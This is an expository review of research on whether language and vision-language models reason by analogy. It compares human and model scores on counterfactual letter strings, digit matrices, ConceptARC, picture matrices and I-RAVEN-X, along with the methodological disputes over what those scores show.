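With the new alphabet and the wider steps, GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten right on four of the six types of problem. It did about as well as before only on removing a repeated letter and sorting letters, which require no letter from outside the string. Even in the ordinary alphabet, wider steps lowered its accuracy to about 30% on extending a sequence and under 20% on replacing the first letter with an earlier one.

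Hodel and West offered another explanation for the human-like pattern of difficulty. People find complicated problems hard, so they probably write down fewer solutions to them, and a model trained on that text would have less to learn from. The model's scores would then fall on the same problems as people's, even if the two did not reason alike.

Researchers call such altered problems counterfactual tasks, a term from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One example is addition in base 9, where 7 plus 5 is written 13. A model that understands addition in general should handle this better than one that has mostly learned base 10. GPT-4 and three other models usually did better than guessing on the altered tasks but worse than on the standard ones, which suggests that they relied partly on general skill and partly on methods specific to the standard versions.

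Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the Digit Matrices were new, so GPT-3 could not have copied the answers. They also argued that the shuffled alphabets tested counting as well as analogy. To solve the problem above, they said, a model has to work out that v is the 16th letter and m the 18th, and language models are bad at counting.

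To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote code to look up the position of each letter, and it scored about as well as the people who tried the same problems (99 people with steps of one letter and 97 with steps of two). Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in the journal version of the reply, added a control. GPT-4 without code got 21.7% right, and the version that could run code got 22.5% when told not to, so the code must have made the difference. GPT-4 also rarely gave the correct distance between two letters in the new alphabet (10.8% correct).

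Hodel and West had published their problems before GPT-4's training text ended, so the researchers made a second alphabet to rule out copying. GPT-4 with code did equally well on it. The sample was small, though, with 120 problems that the researchers marked by hand. On one type of problem, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong because it didn't run code to check the size of the step.

The control is good evidence that trouble with positions caused much of the failure. But besides counting, the code turned an unfamiliar alphabet into ordinary numbers, and "16 changes to 18" is a much more familiar problem. Webb and colleagues accept this and compare it to how people restate a strange problem as one they know. Their critics could reply that a solver with a general idea of "next" wouldn't need the translation into numbers.

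In their reply, Webb and colleagues also make an argument that weakens their original inference. To explain how GPT-4 could be good at analogy and bad at counting, they write that mental processes are separable and that there is "no particular reason to expect" them to go together in machines as they do in people. By the same reasoning, a machine could be good at digit matrices and bad at other analogies, so the correlations in people can't show that a machine's success on digit matrices extends to other analogies.

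### Lewis and Mitchell's tests

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell had already reported a similar drop on altered letter strings in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. Their larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), tested people and GPT models on original and altered versions of the letter strings, digit matrices and stories.

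For the letter strings, they shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols. They recruited 263 people online. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar, and worst with symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, including the ordinary one, people solved 75% of the simplest problems, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The gap narrowed on more complicated problems, partly because people also did badly on them. On problems with one complication, people solved 36% and GPT-3 33%.

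Lewis and Mitchell dispute that these problems require counting. To find the letter after v, a solver only has to look at the list and read off g. In their tests, GPT-4 always gave the correct next letter in a shuffled alphabet, and it gave the correct previous letter 97% of the time when the letters involved had moved. So GPT-4 could find the next letter in the new alphabet but often failed to use this ability in analogies. This answers the counting argument better for steps of one letter than for steps of two, where a solver does have to keep track of distance.

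They also object that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter-string problems to avoid arithmetic. Solvers were supposed to notice sameness, succession and grouping, and knowing that t is the 20th letter was not meant to help.

Other researchers gave children a similar test. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on simple letter strings in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. Lewis and Mitchell report that the models did poorly compared with people on the altered versions.

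#### Moving the gap

The Digit Matrices test matters more for the link between the two kinds of puzzle because it alters the task that Webb and colleagues had presented as new. Lewis and Mitchell made two changes. In one version, the gap could be in any of the nine cells instead of always at the bottom right. The puzzle at the start of the section would then look like this, with the original answer filled in and a different cell missing.

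| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 5 | ? | 3 7 |
| Row 2 | 1 9 | 2 7 | 3 5 |
| Row 3 | 1 7 | 2 5 | 3 9 |

The rules are the same, and the answer is 2 9. The other version kept the gap in its usual place but used symbols instead of digits. It had no progressions, because symbols have no natural order. They gave 301 people ten puzzles each, all from the same version. GPT-3 was no longer available, so they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

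| Solver | Original | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

GPT-4 scored nine points higher than people on the original puzzles, much as GPT-3 had outscored the students, but 29 points lower than people when the blank cell was in a different position. Two later versions of GPT-4 did no better than the one in the table.

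The models might have misunderstood the new format, so Lewis and Mitchell asked them to say where the gap was in a simple grid. GPT-4 located it correctly in all nine positions and GPT-3.5 in six. GPT-4 could therefore find the gap but often failed to fill it. Difficulty with counting can't explain these failures, because the solver doesn't need to number anything.

A likelier explanation is that these models learned to continue text. When the gap is at the end, the model can simply continue the pattern it has just read. If the gap is in the first row, the model has to apply what it read later to an earlier place in the text. People can look back and forth between rows, so the gap's position hardly matters to them.

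If that explanation is right, the 81% came partly from the ability to find rules and partly from a convenient format. GPT-4 could still find rules, since it got 48% and an answer written from scratch would almost never be right by luck. But the original scores made its ability look more flexible than it was. This was not apparent from the students' scores, because the format made no such difference for people.

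The results with symbols are evidence in the models' favour. If GPT-4 had relied on familiar runs of digits, such as 3, 5, 7, unfamiliar symbols should have lowered its score sharply, and they did not. However, the symbol puzzles left out progressions, which are among the harder rules, and this could hide a small drop. GPT-4's score did fall slightly on logic puzzles, which had the same rules in both versions.

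#### Stories in a different order

Lewis and Mitchell also tested the 18 story analogies with different characters and objects. They had noticed that GPT-4's score depended on whether the right answer came first. In their own test, GPT-4 answered all 18 correctly when the right answer came first and 13 when it came second. The 245 people they tested scored 78% in either order.

They then reworded each right answer so that it no longer matched the original story sentence by sentence. GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%, so people evidently relied partly on surface similarity too. With only 18 stories, the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. The effect of order is harder to dismiss, because Webb and colleagues' own data had shown the same bias.

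Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models may have some ability to reason abstractly, but that it often isn't robust. This is compatible with much of what Webb and colleagues claim, since a skill can be real and still fail when its setting changes. The two groups disagree mainly about which failures matter. Webb and colleagues set aside a failure if it comes from a separate skill, such as counting or physical reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell expect a general ability to hold up under changes that don't trouble people. Webb and colleagues can't easily set aside failures caused by moving the gap, because it is hard to name a separate skill that the change requires, other than applying a rule in a different place.

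### Sentences instead of digits

Some linguists object to the digit matrices themselves. In *Blackbird Language Matrices*, Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call them "simplistic transcriptions of visual stimuli" and suspect that the transcription may give away part of the solution. In the example with circles and squares, it does so by separating number from shape. The digits no longer pose the difficulty of interpreting a picture, and they lack the structure of the language that language models learn from.

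Their alternative, the Blackbird Language Matrix, applies the idea of Raven's test to sentences. Each matrix is a sequence of sentences that follows several rules, with the last sentence missing. The table shows an invented example that follows their pattern for subject-verb agreement.

| | Subject | First phrase | Second phrase | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The key | to the drawer | | is missing |
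| 2 | The keys | to the drawer | | are missing |
| 3 | The key | to the drawers | | is missing |
| 4 | The keys | to the drawers | | are missing |
| 5 | The key | to the drawer | of the desk | is missing |
| 6 | The keys | to the drawer | of the desk | are missing |
| 7 | The key | to the drawers | of the desk | is missing |
| 8 | ? | | | |

The subject switches between singular and plural in every sentence, and the first phrase switches every two sentences. The second phrase appears from the fifth sentence onwards. The verb always agrees with the subject, however many nouns come between them. The answer is "The keys to the drawers of the desk are missing."

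The wrong options show whether a solver's mistake is in the pattern or the language, which a digit matrix can't show. "The keys to the drawer of the desk are missing" is good English but breaks the sequence, so a model that picks it has a problem with the pattern. "The keys to the drawers of the desk is missing" fits the sequence but breaks the grammar, so a model that picks it has a problem with the language.

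Merlo and colleagues have built such puzzles around seven grammatical patterns, some of them in several languages, including French, Italian and Romanian. One pattern involves verbs like "load", where "she loaded hay on the truck" and "she loaded the truck with hay" describe the same event but swap the positions of the hay and the truck. Solvers have to identify phrases and their roles, much as they have to identify figures and their attributes in Raven's test. Simple networks trained on the puzzles do fairly well.

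A Blackbird Language Matrix requires both the rule-finding of a matrix puzzle and the learned knowledge that a word analogy needs. Matrix puzzles were meant to remove the need for such knowledge. A person who doesn't know English can solve a matrix of shapes but not the puzzle about keys. Relying on knowledge of a language suits the purpose of Blackbird Language Matrices, which is to study what language models know about grammar, but makes them less suitable for testing whether a model can reason about rules in unfamiliar material.

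### Newer models

GPT-3 and the versions of GPT-4 in these experiments are long out of date, and Lewis and Mitchell did not test models trained to reason at length before answering. In November 2026, *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* used Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems to test five newer models on 1,200 problems each.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
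|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Participants in Webb and colleagues' study solved 51.5% of the problems with steps of two letters. Four of the five models beat that, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. Even at its low reasoning setting, it solved 89.3% of the problems with steps of one letter. A shuffled alphabet is therefore no longer a general weakness of language models, as it seemed to be in 2023.

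Some models still do worse when the steps widen, and GLM-5.3 lost half its score. Several models also had trouble replacing a wrong letter to restore a sequence, a type of problem that GPT-3 had failed too. With steps of two letters, Kimi-K3 got 48% of these problems right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. All the problems use a single shuffled alphabet that has been public since 2023, so it may have been in some models' training data. Repeating the test with new alphabets would show whether that raised their scores.

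The 2026 test did not include matrices, so it does not show whether the newest models still have difficulty when the gap is in the first row. GPT-5.4 may well solve such matrices, since letter-string problems also require applying a rule in a new place. But success on letter strings does not establish success on matrices, and the same kind of inference caused the dispute over GPT-3.

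## Models that read text and models that read images, 2023 to 2026

The Digit Matrices gave models the contents of each cell as text, whereas a person taking Raven's test has to work them out from a picture. By 2023 vision-language models could also attempt the printed puzzles, but they performed so poorly that most researchers kept using text. Camposampiero and colleagues call this standard practice and point out that it skips part of the task, because whoever writes the text has already decided which attributes matter and recorded every value without error.

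Testing one model on text and image versions of the same puzzles can show how much harder the puzzles become when the model has to read a picture. If the two versions use different puzzles, one set may be harder than the other. The comparison is more useful if researchers can also tell whether a wrong answer came from misreading the picture or from missing the rule.

### Character strings and RAVEN pictures

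*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* compares ten models released in 2025 on its 140 RAVEN pictures and 200 text puzzles. Each text puzzle is a grid of character strings, with one rule for the rows and another for the columns. Here is an invented example in that style.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | gk | 4719 | &!%@+= |
| Row 2 | rb | 3805 | !+=%&@ |
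| Row 3 | mw | 6102 | (missing) |

In each row the strings have two, four and six characters, and each column contains only letters, only digits or only symbols, so any string of six symbols is correct. Other puzzles use rules about alphabetical order, the number of vowels or the type of the first character. The solver either picks from eight options or writes a string, which a program checks against the rules.

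Nine people each solved 15 puzzles of both kinds. For the pictures, the researchers took a human score of 81.4% from the original RAVEN study, although the students in that study averaged 84.41%. The table shows the human scores beside those of three models. The picture scores are averages over RAVEN's seven layouts.

| Solver | Text, eight options | Text, written answer | Pictures, eight options |
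|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% | 10.0% |
| People | 43.0% | 44.4% | 81.4% |

All three models beat the people on the multiple-choice text puzzles, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast also beat them on written answers. On pictures, all three did far worse than the people. Qwen3-VL-235B did best of the ten models on pictures, with 49.3%, and two models scored 10%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

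The researchers go too far in concluding that models did worse on pictures than on text because of a weakness in the models and not the task. They base this on people doing better on pictures, but the text puzzles are not RAVEN puzzles rewritten as strings. They have their own rules, and a person may not think to count vowels. Nobody knows how people would do on the RAVEN puzzles in text form, or how the models would do on the string puzzles as pictures. The human text scores are also rough, since they come from nine people whose scores varied widely. Leaving the text puzzles aside, models in 2025 solved at most half of a set of picture puzzles on which college students had scored above 80%.

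Another test in the same benchmark allows a fairer comparison because it presents the same game as text and as a picture. The player searches for tokens hidden in boxes, opening one box at a time, and needless moves lower a score that runs from 0 to 1. On the hard version, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 with text and 0.005 with only a picture. More than half of its guesses on the picture version named a box that did not exist. Eleven people scored 0.84 with text and 0.89 with pictures. When the researchers added text to the picture, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99. The game has no rule to discover, so these results are good evidence of trouble with pictures in general but weak evidence about matrix puzzles.

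In their written reasoning on the picture matrices, models described features that weren't there. On the text matrices, they sometimes ignored a simple rule in favour of a complicated one. In one puzzle whose rule concerned the type of character, Gemini 3 Pro looked for an arithmetic series in the lengths of the strings. Among four models whose reasoning the researchers could switch off, accuracy on the multiple-choice text puzzles rose when it was off. The researchers suggest that the wrong options confuse a model that considers them at length.

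### The same puzzles as digits and as images

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, allows a cleaner comparison. He intended it as a measure of humanlike fluid intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. In one task, several objects are stacked in the grid, and the top and bottom ones disappear. The layout is close to "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to what?", but the solver has to produce the whole grid rather than choose from a set of options.

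Researchers nearly always give ARC grids to models as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. In late 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 76% of a set of ARC tasks at low effort and 88% at high effort, and Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough".

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* whether such scores show the ability ARC was meant to test. They used ConceptARC, a simpler 2023 set of 480 tasks built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Melanie Mitchell, who had worked on Copycat and the altered Digit Matrices, helped create ConceptARC and took part in the new study. The researchers gave three reasoning models from 2025 the same tasks as digits and as images, with and without the ability to write and run Python code.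 The human score comes from people who saw the tasks as images in the 2023 study.

| Solver | Text | Images | Text, with Python | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 55.0% | 6.9% |
| People | | 73% | | |

When given the puzzles as text, o3 did slightly better than people, but it solved about one in eighteen when given the images that people had seen. The puzzles and the reasoning effort were the same, so the format must account for the drop. OpenAI's older GPT-4o also did worse on images, solving 14.6% of the puzzles as text and none as images.

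Much of the models' difficulty with images came from misreading them. They often got the size of the grid wrong, which made the answer wrong because the researchers accepted only exact matches. When the models could use Python, the researchers found signs of misperception in 49% of o3's answers to image tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 because the model could use it to run image-processing software on the picture. Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its score from 68.3% to 77.1% on text but left it at about 6% on images.

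Writing out the answer was also part of the difficulty. In "clean up" tasks, the solver removes stray cells and reproduces everything else. In "count" tasks, the answer is often a single short row. With Python and the images, o3 solved 23% of the clean-up tasks and 53% of the counting tasks, while people solved 89% and 61%. On text, o3 was still far behind people at cleaning up (47%) but ahead of them at counting (80%). A matrix test with eight options only requires the solver to choose an answer, so the sharp drop on ConceptARC probably overstates how badly the same models would do on a matrix in pictures.

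### Right answers from other rules

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. To get closer to measuring competence, Beger and colleagues had each model state its rule along with its answer. They sorted the rules into those that matched the idea behind the task, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples.

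The task with the stacked objects shows the difference. Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, as the designers intended. Gemini's was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. That rule happened to fit every example, but it depends on which digits were assigned to the colours, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The rule from o3, to remove all the smallest objects, did not fit the examples.

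About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct answers on text came with a rule of the second or third kind, compared with about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. The next table compares how often each solver produced the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. All the models could use Python.

| Solver | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
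| o3, text | 76% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 46% |
| o3, images | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 24% |
| People, images | 73% | at least 54% |

On images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, four times as often in Gemini's case. On text, o3 and Gemini produced the correct grid more often than they stated the intended rule, but Claude did not. Claude and o3 stated the intended rule equally often on text, although o3's grid accuracy was 20 points higher. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can greatly overestimate ability on text and underestimate it on images, but their finding on text fits only o3 and Gemini.

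The human figure is a minimum because the earlier study had collected rules only for correct grids, and about 19% of those rules were too unclear to classify. If all the unclear rules were the intended ones, the figure would be 68%. People were therefore probably better than every model at finding the intended rule, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

It is debatable which rules count as unintended. Four team members independently sorted the same 192 rules and agreed on about 85% of them. One of Gemini's rules for an "inside and outside" task changed any cell next to an empty area that connects to the edge of the grid. The team judged this a stand-in for the idea of containment, but a mathematician might define "outside" in much the same way. The rules about colour numbers are more clearly unintended, because nobody who saw the colours could have come up with them. People given the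 tasks as digits might use such shortcuts too, but no one has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score on digits shows humanlike abstraction, which their results undermine whatever people would do.

The rule a model states may also not be the one it used. The rule and the grid agreed in more than 90% of the cases the team checked, but a model could have described its answer after the fact. When the researchers ran 48 tasks three times, the same model stated the same kind of rule each time for only a little over half of the tasks.

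Beger and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the public tasks from ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, replacing each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0. Accuracy was substantially lower in both runs on both sets, even though the choice of characters is arbitrary and should not matter. The same change had lowered GPT-4's score on the Digit Matrices by only two points. The researchers, who call the study preliminary, suspect that newer models have trained on so many ARC tasks in digits that they have adapted to the format.

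### New tasks with ten tests each

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it. *ConceptARC at Scale*, published by Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues in November 2026, describes a program that writes new tasks for the same 16 concepts. The program builds each task from a layout (say, a hollow rectangle among scattered markers), a way of choosing objects (those inside the rectangle) and an action (colour them green). The researchers used it to make 1,600 tasks, all checked by hand. Each has three examples and ten test grids, compared with three test grids in the original. They gave the tasks as text to eight models whose weights are public.

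Qwen3.5-27B did best, solving 63.5% of the test grids, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.0% and GPT-OSS-120B with 45.4%. The eight models averaged 54.4% on the original ConceptARC tasks and 31.2% on the new ones. Earlier exposure to the original tasks may explain some of the drop, but the new tasks may also be harder. In the new counting tasks, for instance, the solver draws the count as coloured stripes on top of the grid instead of in a separate bar.

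Testing a model on ten grids per task shows how reliably it applies a rule. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one of the ten right on 93% of tasks but all ten on only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to apply a rule consistently. But if successes were spread at random over the test grids, a model with 63.5% accuracy would get all ten right on about 1% of tasks. The actual figure of 23% means that on many tasks the model has found the rule and applies it well. Careless slips also lower this score a lot, since a solver who always knew the rule but had a 10% chance of miscopying each grid would get all ten right on only 35% of tasks.

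Mondorf and colleagues also examined the lists of numbers that represent a task inside a model after it has read the examples. In the middle and later layers of Qwen3.5-27B, tasks with the same action tended to have similar representations even when the tasks looked different. A task with the same action was closer to a given task than one with a different action up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For tasks that shared a ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5% at the layer where the first figure peaked. When the researchers compared only tasks whose grids looked alike, the 73% fell by less than two points. The model therefore seems to group tasks by something more abstract than appearance, though the groups follow the operation (recolour, remove, move) more closely than the spatial ideas behind the test. The researchers have not shown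 that the model uses these groups when it solves a task.

A much smaller network, with 18 million weights and trained only on the new tasks, got 17.6% of the test grids right after learning from three examples of each task. With 24 examples of each, it got 77.4%, more than any of the language models. As with PGM, enough practice on the same rules can replace the skill of working out a new rule from a few examples, so a high score doesn't necessarily show that skill.

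### Matrices as pictures in 2026

Models released in 2026 read pictures much better. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested 21 vision-language models on 1,391 multiple-choice puzzles of five types: completing a matrix, rotating a figure, finding the odd one out, continuing a sequence and picturing an object in three dimensions. Abstract shapes are used in 788 of the puzzles, and realistic images of everyday objects and scenes in the other 603. Twenty people each solved 30 puzzles with no time limit. The table gives the results for abstract shapes.

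| Puzzle type | Average of 17 older models | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 29% | 60% | 46% | 85% | 80% | 88% |
| Figure rotation | 26% | 55% | 77% | 85% | 85% | 93% |
| Odd one out | 26% | 30% | 60% | 52% | 65% | 92% |
| Sequences | 26% | 26% | 28% | 65% | 80% | 93% |
| Three dimensions | 28% | 35% | 24% | 50% | 45% | 85% |

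On matrix puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to people. The human score is based on 60 answers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 94%, and both of the model's scores fall in that range. The model was run once at each of two effort settings, and the scores differed by seven puzzles out of 141, so there is no good reason to think it does worse with more effort.

OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 solved 44% of the same matrices. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score may come partly from extended reasoning, which GPT-5.2 ran without. Some of the abstract puzzles come from public exam materials. The researchers changed the shapes, counts or styling but kept the rules, and they acknowledge that some of these puzzles may still have been in a model's training data.

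A better score on matrices did not always come with a better score on similar puzzles. A sequence puzzle is much like a single row of a matrix, with figures that change by a rule and the next figure missing, and people did about equally well on both. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 60% of the matrices but did no better than the older models on sequences. Claude Opus 5 also did better on matrices than on sequences, though by a smaller margin. Three-dimensional puzzles remained hard for every model. Averaged over the five puzzle types, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71% at high effort, and people scored 90%.

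The models ranked differently on matrices made of realistic images of everyday objects than on matrices made of shapes. On the realistic set, people scored 97%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 90% and Claude Opus 5 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80% on both sets. Everyday objects are easier to name than arrangements of shapes, which may help a model that does much of its reasoning in words. But the researchers wrote the two sets separately, so the realistic puzzles could be easier, as the human scores suggest.

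### Telling seeing from reasoning

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tried to find out which step fails. They chose 209 of the realistic puzzles (98 matrices, 51 odd-one-out puzzles and 60 sequences) whose contents a person can put fully into words without giving away the rule. For each one they prepared a reference description, which GPT-5.2 drafted and people checked. The test then had three steps:

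1. The model described the puzzle as if to someone who could not see it, explained its reasoning and chose an answer, all in one response.
2. GPT-5.2 compared the model's description with the reference and marked it right or wrong. Its verdicts matched those of human judges 93% of the time.
3. The researchers calculated how often the answer was right among the puzzles that the model had described correctly.

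A model that describes a puzzle correctly but answers it incorrectly presumably made its mistake after perceiving the image. The table gives the researchers' results. The last column is calculated from the others and covers the puzzles that the model described incorrectly.

| Model | All puzzles right | Described correctly | Right after a correct description | Right after a wrong description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
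| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 27% | 12% | 52% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52% | 62% | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 92% | 91% | 2 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 86% | 91% | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 88% | 85% | 88% | 28 of 32 |

The three strongest models missed 9% to 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly. The researchers conclude that describing a puzzle accurately is not enough to answer it reliably. People missed only 2% to 3% of puzzles of these three types in the researchers' sample of all the realistic puzzles, so ambiguous puzzles do not fully explain the models' errors.

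The last column shows a limit of the method. The three older models did badly when their descriptions were wrong, as they should if the answer depends on the description. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were right about nine times in ten whether or not they had described the puzzle correctly. Either GPT-5.2 marked descriptions wrong for slips that did not affect the answer, or the models used details of the picture that they had not written down. The researchers warn of both possibilities, and add that a reasoning model may have worked out its answer before it writes the description. For the newest models, a wrong description is therefore not evidence that the model failed to see what it needed. A correct description is still some evidence that it did, so the 9% to 12% are probably mostly reasoning errors.

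The researchers also gave three of the models the checked description along with the picture. LLaVA improved by 42 points on sequences and 15 on matrices. GPT-4o, which had described most puzzles well on its own, improved by only two points on matrices and still missed 10% to 17% of each type. This supports the same conclusion for GPT-4o, since most of its errors remained even when it was given the description. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not part of this test.

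Tools for working on images helped here too, as they had on ConceptARC. When o3 could crop, zoom and rotate the pictures and run code, its average score rose from 34% to 50% on the abstract puzzles and from 36% to 47% on the abstract matrices. The largest gains, about 50 points each, were on realistic images of rotated figures and of three-dimensional objects. The gains can't all be attributed to better perception, because the tools also gave o3 more time and a way to calculate.

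### Text puzzles with imperfect descriptions

Another way to study the gap is to leave out the image and make the text as messy as a real act of seeing. Camposampiero and colleagues did this with I-RAVEN-X, an extension of I-RAVEN, the repaired version of RAVEN. They tested two reasoning models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, and compared them with ARLC, their neuro-symbolic solver. I-RAVEN-X changes the puzzles in three ways:

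- **Longer rows and larger numbers.** Each row has ten panels instead of three, and an attribute can take up to 1,000 values instead of 10.
- **Irrelevant attributes.** Besides shape, size and colour, every panel has up to ten more attributes with random values. They play the part of background patterns and other details that a viewer has to learn to ignore.
- **Uncertain values.** Instead of "the size is 40", the text gives three neighbouring values with a probability for each, such as 39 at 10%, 40 at 70% and 41 at 20%.

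The solver chooses from eight options, so random guessing would score 12.5% on average. The last three rows of the table are for puzzles with the longer rows and larger numbers. ARLC's scores on the harder versions come from the best of five training runs.

| Version | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 | ARLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 86.6% | 80.6% | 98.6% |
| Longer rows, larger numbers | 81.0% | 82.8% | 98.3% |
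| Plus ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% | 98.8% |
| Plus uncertain values | 75.6% | 63.0% | 85.3% |
| Plus both | 17.0% | 23.2% | 88.0% |

Longer rows and larger numbers barely lowered the reasoning models' scores, an advance on older language models. GPT-4 scored 76.6% on the same version when it received each puzzle in many separate prompts, but it was right on only 8% of the attributes with an arithmetic rule, compared with 61% for o3-mini. Irrelevant attributes and uncertain values each lowered the two reasoning models' scores by 5 to 20 points, and together they brought both models close to guessing. At high effort, o3-mini wrote an average of more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle and reached 31.0%.

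The length of the prompts may explain some of this. An I-RAVEN puzzle with one figure per panel needs 24 values, three for each of eight panels. The hardest version has 13 attributes in each of 29 panels, or 377 values, not counting the answer options, and each uncertain value is written as several numbers. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that such long prompts may impair the models. They report no human scores, and most people would need pen and paper for the hardest version.

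The true value always has a probability above one half, however, so a solver can turn the puzzle back into one with exact values by keeping only the most likely of each three candidates. On puzzles with exact values, o3-mini scored 69.8% even with ten irrelevant attributes. Either it did not simplify the uncertain puzzle this way, or it could not do so reliably with so many numbers.

ARLC gives irrelevant attributes little weight when choosing an answer. For each attribute, it estimates how well each of its rules fits the first two rows, then divides the attribute's contribution by the entropy of those estimates, a measure of how evenly they are spread. An attribute counts for a lot if one rule fits far better than the others, and for little if all the rules fit about equally badly, as they would for random values. With four rules, for instance, an attribute with estimates of 97%, 1%, 1%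 and 1% would count about eight times as much as one with 25% for each. When the attribute values were exact, adding up to ten irrelevant attributes therefore made no difference to ARLC's score.

ARLC's 88.0% on the hardest version was the best of five runs, which averaged 82.9%. Even that average is several times the scores of o3-mini and R1. But ARLC had trained on matrices of this kind and had a built-in method for handling probabilities, whereas the language models had no such method and no training on I-RAVEN-X. They also date from early 2025, before the improvements that let GPT-5.4 solve nearly all the shuffled-alphabet problems. Camposampiero and colleagues concede that ARLC, unlike the language models, can't transfer directly to other kinds of problem.

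## Whether skill carries over between the two, 2025 and 2026

ARLC can solve only matrices, and Turney's programs could compare only words. A large vision-language model can attempt both tests, so researchers no longer have to rely on correlations among people to study whether one ability lies behind both. They can check whether models that do well on one kind of task also do well on another, train a model on one kind of material and test it on another, and examine the numbers inside a model while it solves an analogy.

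### Models that are good at everything

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzes published scores for 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks, in addition to running its own matrix tests. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the published scores. The researchers treat it as a general capability factor, the counterpart of *g* in people.

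The 75% is the average of the ten benchmarks' squared loadings on that factor. As with tests given to people, multiplying two benchmarks' loadings gives the correlation between them that the factor alone would produce. The table shows this product for three pairs.

| Two benchmarks | Loadings | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming) | .943 and .926 | .87 |
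| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and IFBench (following instructions) | .870 and .861 | .75 |
| τ-Bench (conversational agents) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | .818 and .768 | .63 |

The last pair has the two lowest loadings of the ten, but its implied correlation is still higher than the .52 or .53 between word analogies and matrices in people. A correlation of .6 between word analogies and visual analogy puzzles across models would therefore be unremarkable, since even conversing with a customer and answering obscure academic questions, which have little in common, correlate at .63.

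Scores on different tests probably rise together because models differ mostly in size, age, and the amount and quality of their training. A newer, larger model knows more, follows instructions better and makes fewer mistakes, which raises its score on almost any test. Foot length and vocabulary correlate in the same way among children aged 4 to 14, because both grow with age. Companies also train their models for many popular benchmarks at once, which raises those scores together.

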